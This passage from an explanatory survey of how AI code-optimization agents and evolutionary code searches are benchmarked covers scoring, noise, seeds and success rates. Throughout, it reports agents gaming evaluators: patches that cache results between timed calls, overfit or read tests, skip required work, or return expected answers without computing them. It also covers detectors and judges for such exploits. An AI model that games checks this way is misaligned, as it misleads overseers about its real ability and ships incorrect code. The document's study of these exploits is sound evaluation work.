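$$\frac{1}{n}\sum\left(1 - \frac{T_i}{B_i}\right) = 1 - \frac{1}{H}.$$

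Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 67.4% therefore corresponds to a harmonic mean speedup of about 3.1. Failures and slowdowns count as a speedup of 1, the same as leaving the program unchanged, so a few bad tasks can't dominate the score as they do in SWE-fficiency.

Liu and colleagues also report the geometric mean, with each failure counted as a speedup of 1, which ranks some agents differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 saved more time than Claude Opus 5.5 (67.4% against 59.4%), but Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher geometric mean (3.94 against 3.83). Large speedups raise the geometric mean more than they raise time saved, and Claude Opus 5.5 made five programs at least ten times as fast, compared with four for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 also had three failures because its provider's safety filters stopped the runs. It saved 65.6% of the time on the other 29 tasks. Kimi K3 ranks seventh in time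 saved but third in geometric mean.

Stanford AIMS Lab applies the fourth rule to AlgoTune, and also counts a task without a published speedup as a failure. The rule's pass-or-fail threshold of 1.0 makes the results easy to compare, but it is also where noise matters most. Liu and colleagues timed 32 unmodified programs against themselves, and 14 would have passed with a measured speedup of at least 1.0. All 32 would have failed at a threshold of 1.25, which Liu and colleagues also report.

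How capable a model appears can depend on the speedup a benchmark requires. In *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific computing code, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on single-processor programs fell from 0.72 to 0.17 when the required speedup rose from 1.0 to 1.5. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 0.69 to 0.17.

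## Checking that the faster program still does the same job

An evaluator can check a packing of 26 circles completely, because there is only one output and a fixed list of conditions. A sorting routine has to work on any list, but tests run it on only a few. If a new version fails on one list in a thousand, 100 random tests have a 90% chance of all passing.

Searching for speed makes gaps in the tests more dangerous. Skipping a step makes a program faster, so if the tests don't cover that step, the incorrect version scores better than a correct one and the search keeps it, even if no one intends it. A search that tries thousands of programs is also likely to find rare gaps that a single attempt would miss.

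Tests catch many broken programs. In SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues found that the share of patches that failed the tests ranged from 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 45% for GPT-5 mini. Tests miss other faults because the timed input is unlike the test inputs. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for xarray, a Python library for labelled arrays. When printing a very large array, the patched code formatted only the first and last rows. The timed workload printed arrays that large, but the project's tests did not, so the patch was fast and passed every test.

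### A schedule that left out most of the work

Transaction scheduling is a common task for evolutionary code search. A database has to carry out a set of transactions, such as payments between accounts, and some of them must wait for others that use the same data. The program chooses the order. The aim is a short makespan, which is the time until the last transaction finishes, and the score is

$$\frac{10^6}{1 + \text{makespan}}.$$

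The evaluator checked that a schedule listed no transaction twice, but not that it contained all 100 transactions in the workload. Oved, Pony and colleagues came across this gap when one program scored about four times as high as any earlier result in their study of how results depend on the number of seeds (*Evolution or Illusion?*, 2026). The table shows the best program from each of three search frameworks, over three workloads of 100 transactions.

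| Search framework | Transactions scheduled | Makespan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 300 of 300 | 227 | 4,386 |
| OpenEvolve | about 255 of 300 | about 200 | 4,973 |
| AdaEvolve | 3 of 300 | 46 | 21,277 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction per workload and ignored the other 99. The less work a program did, the higher it ranked.

Most researchers would investigate a score as high as 21,277. OpenEvolve's 4,973 is more worrying because it is only 13% above the complete schedule's score and looks like ordinary progress. Oved and colleagues kept both scores in their main results so that readers could compare them with earlier work, and they explain the flaw in an appendix.

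The evaluator also needed to check that the schedule contained every transaction in the workload. Without that check, a program that schedules only one transaction passes on all of the evaluator's randomly drawn workloads, so more test inputs would not have helped.

### GSO's audit of its own results

The first paper on GSO, a benchmark that compares models' patches with those of human experts, warned that models were already trying to overfit the tests. In November 2025, Shetty and Jain (2025) published an audit that used an automated detector to measure how often this happened.

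To compare each model patch with the expert's, the detector assembles a file containing both patches, the relevant tests and a short set of criteria for telling an improvement from an exploit. GPT-5 reads the file several times independently and gives a verdict with reasons each time. The detector adopts the majority verdict and uses the size of the majority as a measure of confidence.

On average, the detector flagged 30% of a model's attempts as exploits, and 18% of attempts were flagged but still passed the correctness tests. The tests therefore caught only about two in five exploits. For OpenAI's o3, as many as 30% of attempts were exploits that passed the tests. Some patches stored the results of earlier calls, some fitted the test inputs too closely, and others removed features to save time.

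These percentages count all attempts, and most of the exploits never became successes on the leaderboard. Shetty and Jain found that the exploit rate fell as they raised the required speed, which suggests that crude shortcuts seldom match an expert's patch. The GSO leaderboard's adjusted scores exclude the exploits this detector finds.

Deng and colleagues show how much this adjustment can matter. They combined GSO's detector with one from SWE-fficiency and applied the combined detector to two models, running each model in both OpenHands, a standard agent program, and their own system, PerfAgent. PerfAgent shows the model which parts of the code take the most time and prompts it to keep improving its patch.

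| Model and software | Successes out of 102 | After removing exploits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 in OpenHands | 21 | 20 |
| GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent | 45 | 40 |
| Kimi-K2 in OpenHands | 10 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 in PerfAgent | 11 | 6 |

In OpenHands, GPT-5.1 had about twice as many successes as Kimi-K2 before the adjustment and five times as many after it. Passing more tests didn't make exploits rarer. In a simpler version of PerfAgent, showing GPT-5.1 the test results as well as the timings raised the share of correct patches from 91.2% to 96.1%, but the detector rejected four successes with or without the test results.

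### Speedups as claims to verify

*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has 12 tasks, each with a correct C program that contains deliberate performance problems. The paper tests seven combinations of a model and agent software. A result counts only after the program passes hidden correctness tests. If the speedup looks suspicious, an expert also reads the code and the record of what the agent did.

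The review found seven exploits among the 84 results. Their recorded speedups before the review included 107.9, 110 and 492.8, while the largest verified speedup in the benchmark was 23.5. In one case, the agent worked out how the tests ran the program and rewrote the program to suit them, without changing the tests.

Cui and colleagues discarded these results and reran the tasks with instructions that explicitly ruled out such shortcuts. One of the seven tasks produced no valid result. The other six reached verified speedups between 1.0 and 13.1.

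The sparse-solver task, which involves solving large systems of equations, shows why a second run is useful. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 had both written programs that produced the expected answer without doing the calculation. In the second run, GPT-5.5 made the program 13.1 times as fast, while Kimi-K2.6's version was slightly slower than the original. The exploits had hidden this large difference in ability, so discarding an exploit without a second run can underrate a model that is capable of a real speedup.

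The verified figures are not very precise, because each combination ran each task once, on one type of machine. A single expert reviewed only the suspicious cases, so an exploit with a believable fivefold speedup could still be among the verified results.

### A corrected evaluator that still rewards the wrong answer

Designers can also fix a flaw in their evaluator and run every system again. Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) did this in *AgentDiscover* for a signal-processing task, in which a program has to remove noise from a signal. The evaluator compared the output with the hidden clean signal and rewarded smoothness, but never checked the output's length. AgentDiscover, a system in which an agent directs its own search, found a program that returned only two data points and scored 0.9259.

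Farahbakhsh and colleagues added the missing check and reran their own system and all four of its competitors.

| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 0.9259 | 0.7948 |
| CORAL | 0.8229 | 0.7790 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.8171 | 0.7635 |
| EvoX | 0.7306 | 0.7288 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.6420 | 0.7286 |

With the stricter evaluator, the ranking stayed the same, but AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL shrank from 0.103 to 0.016. Each score comes from a single run, and the competitors' original scores come from an earlier paper. OpenEvolve's score rose despite the stricter evaluator, so scores also vary between runs, and the 0.016 lead could be due to chance.

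The corrected evaluator also penalizes the clean signal for its own natural ups and downs, so the exactly correct answer scores only 0.727. All five systems scored higher, and above 0.727 a better score may just mean that a program smoothed away more of the real signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out this weakness but kept the formula so that their scores would be comparable with earlier ones.

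They found similar gaps in other tasks. One task was to reorder the rows of a table so that a language model could process it more efficiently. The evaluator did not check that the output contained the original rows, so a program that ignored the input scored 0.994, while the best legitimate program scored 0.737. Their list of faults does not include the gap in transaction scheduling. AgentDiscover scored 4,651 on that task, between the 4,386 for the complete schedule and the 4,973 for the incomplete one, so we can't tell from the score alone whether its schedule was complete.

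### Specialisation and exploits

A program that ignores its input is plainly an exploit, but many fast programs are harder to classify. If a sorting task states that every list contains only whole numbers from 0 to 99, a program can count how often each number occurs and write the numbers out in order, which is much faster than general sorting. This is legitimate specialisation because it works for every list that fits the description, whereas a program that recognises the test lists and returns stored answers is an exploit.

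Cui and colleagues suggest telling them apart by replacing the test data with equivalent data and checking whether each program is still fast and correct. The counting program would pass, and the one with stored answers would fail.

The result depends on what counts as equivalent, which the task's designer has to decide. If the description doesn't mention the range from 0 to 99 but every test list stays within it, a program could sort such lists by counting and use ordinary sorting for the rest. It would be correct on every list but faster only on some. Ma and colleagues allow patches that depend on the input's size or data type, because expert programmers often write them. GSO's instructions rule out tuning the code to the visible test, so its detector might reject the same patch. Both rules are reasonable, because a company that runs one calculation every night wants a program tuned to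 that calculation, while a library's maintainers need code that works well for all their users.

A gap in the evaluator does not prove that a program exploited it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a database task in which the expected results were stored where the agent could read them. The agent wrote a real solution without reading them, so its speedup was legitimate.

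### Storing results between calls

Many programs cache the result of a slow calculation, storing it in case it is needed again. Caching is a legitimate technique, but it can make a benchmark overstate an improvement. In a hypothetical example, a function takes 1 second to compute a result and 0.01 seconds to return a stored one. If the evaluator calls the function ten times with the same data, the average time falls to 0.109 seconds, a 9.2-fold speedup, even though the first call still takes 1 second.

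Ma and colleagues ban storing results between timing runs, and their evaluator starts a fresh process for each run so that nothing carries over. However, the evaluator may call the workload several times within one process. In one example they published, it makes five calls, so storing the result of the first could make that workload look up to five times as fast.

Deng and colleagues saw agents take advantage of this. They gave GPT-5.1 repeated timing feedback on 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, and 62 of its patches reached 95% of the expert's speed. The detector classified 18 of these as exploits, 14 of which stored results or kept some other information between calls. When they reran the agent and timed only the first call, 49 patches reached the target, of which three were exploits. The new rule removed most of the exploits without reducing the number of legitimate successes, which went from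 44 to 46.

Some of the same patches could help real users. One stored the formatted output of pandas tables, because the timed workload kept producing the same six tables. A website that repeatedly displays unchanged tables would benefit. Someone who formats each table once would gain nothing and use more memory. Anyone who edits a table would get outdated output unless the program detected the change.

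Caching is therefore legitimate specialisation if the task description states that users repeat calls with the same data and if the stored result stays correct when the data changes. SWE-fficiency repeats calls to get reliable timings, so the repetition is not evidence of how people use the library. The 14 patches exploited the benchmark, although a maintainer might have accepted one or two of them.

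Another patch the detector rejected is more debatable. It changed the plotting library matplotlib so that the calculation for rotating a shape was delayed until other code needed the result. The timed workload never used the result, so the calculation never ran. But postponing work is a standard technique, and it could save time for a user who rotates a shape several times before drawing it. A timed workload that drew the shape would have measured the real benefit.

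### What the remedies miss

Changing the inputs between calls makes stored answers useless. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, copies the inputs and controls their memory addresses so that a program can't use them to recognise an input. Testing with random inputs, called fuzzing, also finds faults that nobody thought to test for. But it seldom produces rare special cases, and it doesn't help if the evaluator checks the wrong condition, as it did in transaction scheduling.

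Private, held-out tests can show whether a gain extends to new inputs. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a program as an exploit if it fails the private tests, or if it is faster than the baseline on the public tests but not on the private ones. This rule can mislabel programs in both directions. An honest edit that doesn't improve speed could, because of timing noise, show a public speedup of 1.01 and a private one of 0.99, and the rule would count it as an exploit. The rule would not count a program with a public speedup of 10 and a private one of 1.05, although nearly all of its gain disappeared on the private tests.

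Held-out data also has to stay hidden. In a task about balancing work between chips, Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that information about the private data had leaked into the feedback the agent received. Later programs contained the answers and scored 0.201, while the best program that didn't use them scored 0.153.

Expert reviewers can consider a program's purpose as well as its output, but they often disagree. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), human raters initially disagreed about whether 34 of 115 patches were valid, and settled those cases by discussion. An automated judge accepted 22 invalid patches, and 14 of them were among those 34, which suggests that patches that are hard for people to assess tend to be hard for the judge too.

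Automated judges are cheap enough to run on every patch, but their quality varies widely. In *RH-Detect* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest responses, while GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35.3%. Suppose a judge checks 1,000 patches, 100 of them exploits, and catches 90 of the exploits. With Gemini's error rate, it would also flag about 20 of the 900 honest patches. With GPT-5 Nano's, it would flag about 318, so most of the patches it flagged would be honest.

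Asking several judges, or the same judge several times, does not remove the errors they share. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of runs. But on a small set of deliberately difficult cases that people also reviewed, the judges matched the human verdict in only 18 of the 23 cases where they agreed with each other. Errors on a typical case are probably rarer, but the result is a reason for caution about GSO's detector, which relies on repeated votes by one model. Shetty and Jain manually checked hundreds of the exploits it had flagged. Such a check can reveal false alarms, but not exploits that the detector missed.

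In *EvilGenie* (2025), which uses programming-contest problems, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged only one solution to a clearly specified problem and missed no known exploit. According to the paper, judges will probably do worse on large codebases, which GSO and SWE-fficiency use.

Researchers can also use models to look for gaps in a benchmark's checks and close them before its release. However, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that stricter checks sometimes reject valid solutions.

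## Random seeds, repeated runs and search budgets

Even when a program is correct and really is faster, the model may have found it by luck, and the program alone doesn't show how often the model would succeed again.

Chance affects such a result in three places:

- The program that the model is improving may use random numbers. The first version of Cognizant's circle-packing program found the new record for 27 circles in only 10% of its runs.
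- The search framework makes random choices, such as which stored programs to put into the next prompt.
- The model's replies vary, even when the prompt stays the same.

A researcher can usually repeat the random choices of the program and the framework by reusing their seeds. The model's replies are harder to repeat, because users of a commercial model often cannot set a seed.

### A training record with a noisy finish line

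The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Timing stops when the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, falls to 3.28. The original program took 45 minutes in May 2024. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records up to March 2026, by which time training took 1.43 minutes.

Training starts from random numbers, so the same code ends with a slightly different loss each time. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how three Yale students set a record in May 2026. They ran each version of the code ten times on a machine with slightly different chips.

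| Version | Training steps | Time | Mean loss | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing record | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 | 0.00145 |
| Same code, fewer steps | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 | 0.00093 |
| New attention step, fewer steps | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 | 0.00105 |

Leaving out 30 steps saved 1.64 seconds but raised the loss above the target. The students then added a small correction to the model's attention layers, which lowered the loss enough for the shorter training to reach the target. The final version was 0.55 seconds faster than the existing record. At the rate in the first two rows, 0.55 seconds corresponds to about 0.0013 of loss, which is less than one standard deviation between runs of the same code, so a lucky run could look like a record.

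The contest's rules on this have become stricter. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves the rules of November 2024, when a record had to reach a loss of 3.28 and the organiser only suggested aiming for 3.278. The later rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's own page, require entrants to provide enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is at most 3.28. If the true mean were higher, runs this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

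The students' version passes, with a p-value of about 0.0014. djdumpling presents this as the p-value for the improvement in loss over the existing record, but it fits a test against 3.28. The two versions' losses differ by 0.00076, only about 1.3 times the standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. The rules don't require a lower loss than the old record's, so the students' version still passes. The old record's ten runs on the students' machine would have failed the test, because their mean is too close to 3.28 for ten runs to be enough.

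Single runs are not enough because a program can meet the target by chance. Suppose a program's true mean is 3.281, slightly above the 3.28 target, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. One run has a 24% chance of ending below 3.28, and there is a 93% chance that at least one of ten runs will.

The contest waives the test for changes that affect only how the code runs on the hardware, since these should not affect the loss. Later testing showed that records 23 and 24 had a mean loss of 3.281, and records 22 and 25 very probably did too. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, let all four stand. He thought an earlier change of his own had caused the increase and that it would be easy to reverse.

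The test also assumes that entrants post all their runs. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) points out that entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. Someone could run the 3.281 program 40 times and post the ten best logs. The mean of those ten would typically be about 3.2793, so the program would pass. The organiser could prevent this by making fresh runs.

A check that runs the old and new code once each and accepts any improvement, without a significance test, will accept a change with no effect half the time. Anyone allowed to submit such a change five times would have a 97% chance of getting it accepted at least once. When Zanolini and Le tried this kind of check on a small model, it accepted a change that only renamed a variable in 8 of 20 trials.

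Entrants can benefit from chance by making repeated attempts, even when the same file always gets the same score. In ECDSA.Fail, a public contest to improve a circuit, the evaluator derives its 9,024 test inputs from the submitted file. The file contains a number that changes the test inputs but has no effect on the circuit, so entrants can try different numbers until they get a favourable set. Of the 400 accepted entries, 19 changed only this number.

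### Reproducing the records

Each record in the NanoGPT contest comes with its code and its time, so the records can also serve as targets. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) turns the steps between the first 21 records into 19 tasks, leaving out one step that only upgraded a library. An agent receives the code of one record and has to match the speed of the next. It may also get hints about the change, as pseudocode, a description or a short paper. The score is the share of the next record's time saving that the agent recovers. The formula is the same as PerfCodeBench's, but without the limits at 0 and 1. If one record took 200 seconds and the next took 180, an agent that reaches 190 scores 0.5.

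Without hints, all the agents recovered less than 20% of the human speedup on average. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, recovering about 40% with pseudocode and 46% with all three kinds of hint. Starting each task from the agent's own previous program was much harder. In that setup, with all the hints, o3-mini recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

Zhao and colleagues ran every combination of task, hints, model and search framework three times, for a total of 6,840 runs. The results depended on which average they used. By the ordinary mean, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as o3-mini. By the interquartile mean, which covers only the middle half of the results, Claude scored close to zero. A few very good runs had raised its average, while many others had produced code that crashed. Such a model may suit someone who can make ten runs and keep the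 best, but probably not someone who can make only one.

These models are from early 2025, and newer ones have since set records. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They entered a track of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes only to the training method and its settings. Claude Code reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

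The agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. Later sessions built on the results of earlier ones, so the sessions were stages of one search rather than independent repeats. The track has a statistical test to stop entrants from trying seeds until one works, so the record is unlikely to be due to lucky seeds. Nobody knows how often a new search of the same size would beat the human entry.

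### Replies that differ from run to run

A model's temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into its replies. At 0, the model should always pick the most likely next token, so the same prompt should get the same reply. In practice, the reply often varies. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same model at temperature 0 on 980 web-development tasks. On 113 of them (11.5%), one run passed and the other failed. With a second model, the result changed on 104 of 820 tasks. One likely reason is that servers process many users' requests together, and the grouping can change how the arithmetic is rounded.

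*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, November 2026) measured the effect of these differences on an evolutionary code search. The search was run on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, each of which shows a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two initial programs for each puzzle. The search then altered and recombined these programs, with up to six more calls to the model.

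Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran this search eight times with the same search seed and the same initial programs, so that only the model's later replies could differ. Scores varied between runs on 23 of the 120 puzzles. The total ranged from 63.3 to 68.3 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86. The totals are not whole numbers because some puzzles have several parts. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.6, so a lead of three puzzles in a single comparison would be weak evidence that one method is better.

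The initial programs vary as well. In a version of the search that made no further model calls, the totals from three new sets of initial programs had a standard deviation of 2.24, compared with only 0.19 for four repetitions with a single set. A researcher who reruns the search from one saved set of replies can therefore underestimate the real variation by a factor of ten.

Saved replies are still useful for comparing two methods. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues gave the same initial programs to their evolutionary search and to a method that submitted them unchanged. In three draws, the search solved 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 more puzzles. A lucky or unlucky draw affected both methods, so three comparisons are enough to show the search's advantage.

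Scores also vary between runs of agents that work for hours. Liu and colleagues ran each of two agents three times independently on Accelerate Bench, and the overall scores had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points. About a third of the variance came from timing and correctness checks and the rest from the agents' searches, although three runs are too few to divide it precisely. If each agent is run only once, a lead of a few points therefore doesn't show which is better.

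### The expected best of *k* runs

People who run a search several times usually keep the best result, so the average score across runs can be a poor guide to what they will get. A better measure is the expected best of $k$ runs, which is the highest score in a set of $k$ runs, averaged over many such sets.

A researcher who has completed $n$ runs can calculate this exactly for any smaller number of runs. The scores in ascending order, $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$, are called order statistics. The expected best of $k$ runs, chosen at random from the $n$, is

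$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_{(i)}.$$

The denominator is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$. The numerator is the number of those choices in which $x_{(i)}$ is the best score, which requires the other $k-1$ runs to come from the $i-1$ runs below it.

Suppose that five runs of a method score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The average is 4. There are ten ways to choose two of the runs. The higher score is 2 in one pair, 3 in two pairs, 4 in three and 10 in four, so the expected best of two is

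$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 3 + 3 \times 4 + 4 \times 10}{10} = 6.$$

A second method always scores 5.

| Runs | Expected best, variable method | Expected best, constant method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |

The variable method does worse than the constant method with one run but better with two, so neither is better in general. The constant method suits a user who needs an answer from one run, while the variable method suits a mathematician who is trying to break a record and can check every result.

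The estimate is least reliable when $k$ is close to $n$. There is only one way to choose all five runs, so the expected best is the highest score so far. If the 10 was rare luck, the best of another five runs might be much lower.

Measurement noise in the scores causes a different problem. Suppose that 20 programs are equally fast and that each timing has a random error of about 1%. The program with the best time will then appear about 1.9% faster than it is, only because it was picked as the best of 20. This error grows with the number of programs. The remedy is to time the winner again and report only the new measurements.

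### Forty seeds on five tasks

Papers on evolutionary code search usually report one seed per method, and sometimes up to three. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), Oved and colleagues at IBM tested whether the ranking of methods would stay the same with more seeds. They compared three strategies, EvoX, OpenEvolve and AdaEvolve, using the same model (GPT-5 mini) and the same evaluators. Each strategy ran with 40 seeds on each task and 200 iterations per seed, which makes 8,000 proposed programs per strategy and task, or 120,000 in total.

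The five tasks were:

- PRISM, scheduling work on servers that run language models
- Cloudcast, sending data to several cloud locations at low cost
- transaction scheduling, the database task
- circle packing in a square
- the Heilbronn problem, placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible

Oved and colleagues used the logs to calculate the expected best score for every combination of 1 to 40 seeds and 1 to 200 iterations. The table shows the scores after 200 iterations. Higher scores are better on every task.

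| Task | Seeds | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1 | 26.254 | 26.240 | **26.285** |
| | 40 | 26.256 | 26.256 | **26.788** |
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | 1 | 1.19 | 1.33 | **1.50** |
| | 40 | **1.82** | 1.52 | 1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1 | 4,255 | 4,229 | **4,766** |
| | 40 | 4,386 | 4,973 | **21,277** |
| Circle packing | 1 | **2.6141** | 2.5472 | 2.6137 |
| | 40 | **2.6360** | 2.6234 | 2.6358 |
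| Heilbronn (hundredths) | 1 | 2.955 | 2.931 | **3.039** |
| | 40 | **3.523** | 3.388 | 3.498 |

On Cloudcast, the number of seeds would have changed which strategy a paper recommended. AdaEvolve came first and EvoX last with one seed, but with forty seeds EvoX came first and AdaEvolve second. OpenEvolve fell from second place to last. The winner also changed on the Heilbronn problem. On PRISM, AdaEvolve won at both seed counts, but its lead over the runner-up grew from 0.03 to 0.53. The transaction-scheduling scores at forty seeds show little about the strategies, because the evaluator accepted incomplete schedules.

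Circle packing shows how much a best result can overstate a system's typical performance. With forty seeds and a small model, EvoX's best result matched the best-known packing of 26 circles to four decimals. With the same model, its average single run reached a sum of radii of only 2.6141, well below the 2.634 that people had achieved before 2025.

Oved and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed budget between more seeds and more iterations. With a tenth of the full budget, about 800 programs, the best split on PRISM was four seeds of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 seeds of 22 iterations for OpenEvolve. With the full budget of 8,000 programs, EvoX reached its highest expected score on PRISM with 32 seeds of 60 iterations, so more than three-quarters of the programs did not improve that score. These splits may matter little in practice, because running forty full-length seeds instead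 of one raised EvoX's score on PRISM by only 0.002.

Zhao and colleagues had similarly found in the NanoGPT tasks that many separate attempts, each starting from the original code, generally did as well as a search that made the same number of attempts but built on its earlier ones.

The study makes a strong case against ranking methods by one seed, but it doesn't settle which strategy is best. Each forty-seed score is the highest result from forty runs. If only one EvoX run reached 1.82 on Cloudcast, and the true rate is one run in forty, a new set of forty runs would miss that score 36% of the time. Oved and colleagues redrew some graphs without the best seeds because a few lucky ones can hide the general trend. They also estimated how often a smaller budget gives a different ranking from the full one. That probability has to be zero at forty seeds, because forty is the full budget, so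 it can't show that forty seeds are enough.

The rankings might also change with a stronger model or a budget in dollars. Oved and colleagues measured the budget by the number of proposed programs, and a strategy that makes extra model calls to guide its search can cost more for the same number of programs.

They recommend reporting results for the whole grid of seeds and iterations, which takes no extra compute once someone has made the runs and kept the logs. But the runs themselves take a lot of compute, and the best split between seeds and iterations is known only after they finish. A fair test of a split would use new runs.

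### From one success to a success rate

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions in 4 of 140 runs, a success rate of 2.9%. Romera-Paredes and colleagues succeeded much more often on a related problem, constructing large "admissible sets", which mathematicians use to combine small cap sets into bigger ones. On that problem, 60% of the runs found a set of the full possible size.

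If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent runs is $1 - (1-p)^k$.

| Runs | Success rate 2.9% (cap set) | Success rate 60% (admissible set) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 60% |
| 4 | 11% | 97% |
| 20 | 44% | Almost 100% |
| 104 | 95% | Almost 100% |

A team that did only 20 runs would probably have missed the cap set and might have concluded that FunSearch couldn't find it. Four successes in 140 runs are consistent with a true success rate between about 1% and 7%, so a 95% chance of at least one success could require anywhere from about 40 runs to nearly 400.

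The 136 failures don't weaken the mathematical result, but they matter for predicting how the next run will go or estimating how much a similar result would cost.

The records set by AI agents in the NanoGPT contest rarely come with details of the search behind them. *Aster* (2026) reports that the Aster system cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. This is one of four records up to March 2026 that name an AI agent alongside a human. METR notes that the number of failed attempts, the computing costs and the amount of human direction behind these records are unknown. Eight iterations could therefore be typical for Aster or the best of many searches.

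Sometimes a later study supplies a missing success rate. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI did not say how much computing the model had used. *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* (Huang, 2026) then reported eight runs of a simple agent built on a public model released almost a month before the announcement. The agent had no web access, and all eight runs produced a correct or essentially correct disproof, using an average of about 107,000 reasoning tokens each.

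Eight successes in eight runs are strong evidence that this agent can solve this problem reliably. If its true success rate were below 69%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all eight. But Huang chose a problem that a model had already solved, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would succeed on problems that are still open.

### What to disclose for each claim

One valid result is enough to show that a record has fallen, but other claims need more evidence.

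| Claim | What the researchers must disclose |
|---|---|
| A record fell | The solution or program, and the evaluator with its tolerances; for a noisy score, every new measurement of the final program |
| The system succeeds reliably | The number of independent runs, and the result of each one, including crashes |
| One method is better than another | All scores for both methods with equal budgets, and whether the ranking changes with the budget |
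| The result was cheap to find | All model calls, money and computing time, including failed runs and those used to tune the search |
| Other people can repeat the run | The exact model version, settings, seeds and saved replies |

Outsiders can't fully repeat a run on a closed system, even when they know all the run's settings. Peran and colleagues therefore want papers to label results from such systems.

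Showing that a method is reliable can take hundreds of runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which is about repeating the training of AI models, calculates how many are needed. To show that a method fails at most 10% of the time, with a 10% risk of being wrong, researchers need 22 runs without a failure, or 59 runs with no more than two. To show a failure rate of at most 1%, with a 1% risk of being wrong, they need 459 runs without a failure.

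Good methods can fail this test too. A method that fails only 5% of the time has a 32% chance of getting through 22 runs without a failure. Researchers who expect a failure rate near 5% should plan for more runs, but they have to choose the number before they start. If they keep adding runs until the results look good enough, the stated risk of error no longer holds.

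## How much of a gain comes from the model

A system that succeeds in every run is reliable, but its language model may not deserve the credit. The model works inside a search framework, on a problem that somebody has prepared for it. At least six things besides the model's own ideas can raise the score:

- Formulation: people decide what a program has to produce and which solutions it may consider.
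- Hints: the prompt may name a promising method or the value to beat.
- Search framework: the software may get more out of the same model by choosing good programs to build on.
- Numerical tuning: the same method can score higher with better-chosen numbers.
- Library solvers: the program may pass the hardest part to an optimization routine that specialists wrote.
- Memory: the model's training data may contain the solution.

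In its first AlphaEvolve report, Google DeepMind says that people define the problem and AlphaEvolve works out how to solve it. Defining the problem can take a lot of mathematics before the model writes any code.

### Simple sampling against a search framework

Gideoni and colleagues tested how much a search framework adds by comparing one with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling repeatedly sends the model the same prompt, runs every program and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for programs in batches of 20. The prompt for each later batch includes three working programs picked at random from the previous batch, regardless of their scores. After ten batches, it starts afresh.

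The framework was ShinkaEvolve, which has tens of settings. All three methods were tested on nine problems from the first AlphaEvolve report, with a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and a prompt containing little mathematical advice. For ShinkaEvolve, $20 paid for 500 to 800 programs.

| Problem | Better is | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
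| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
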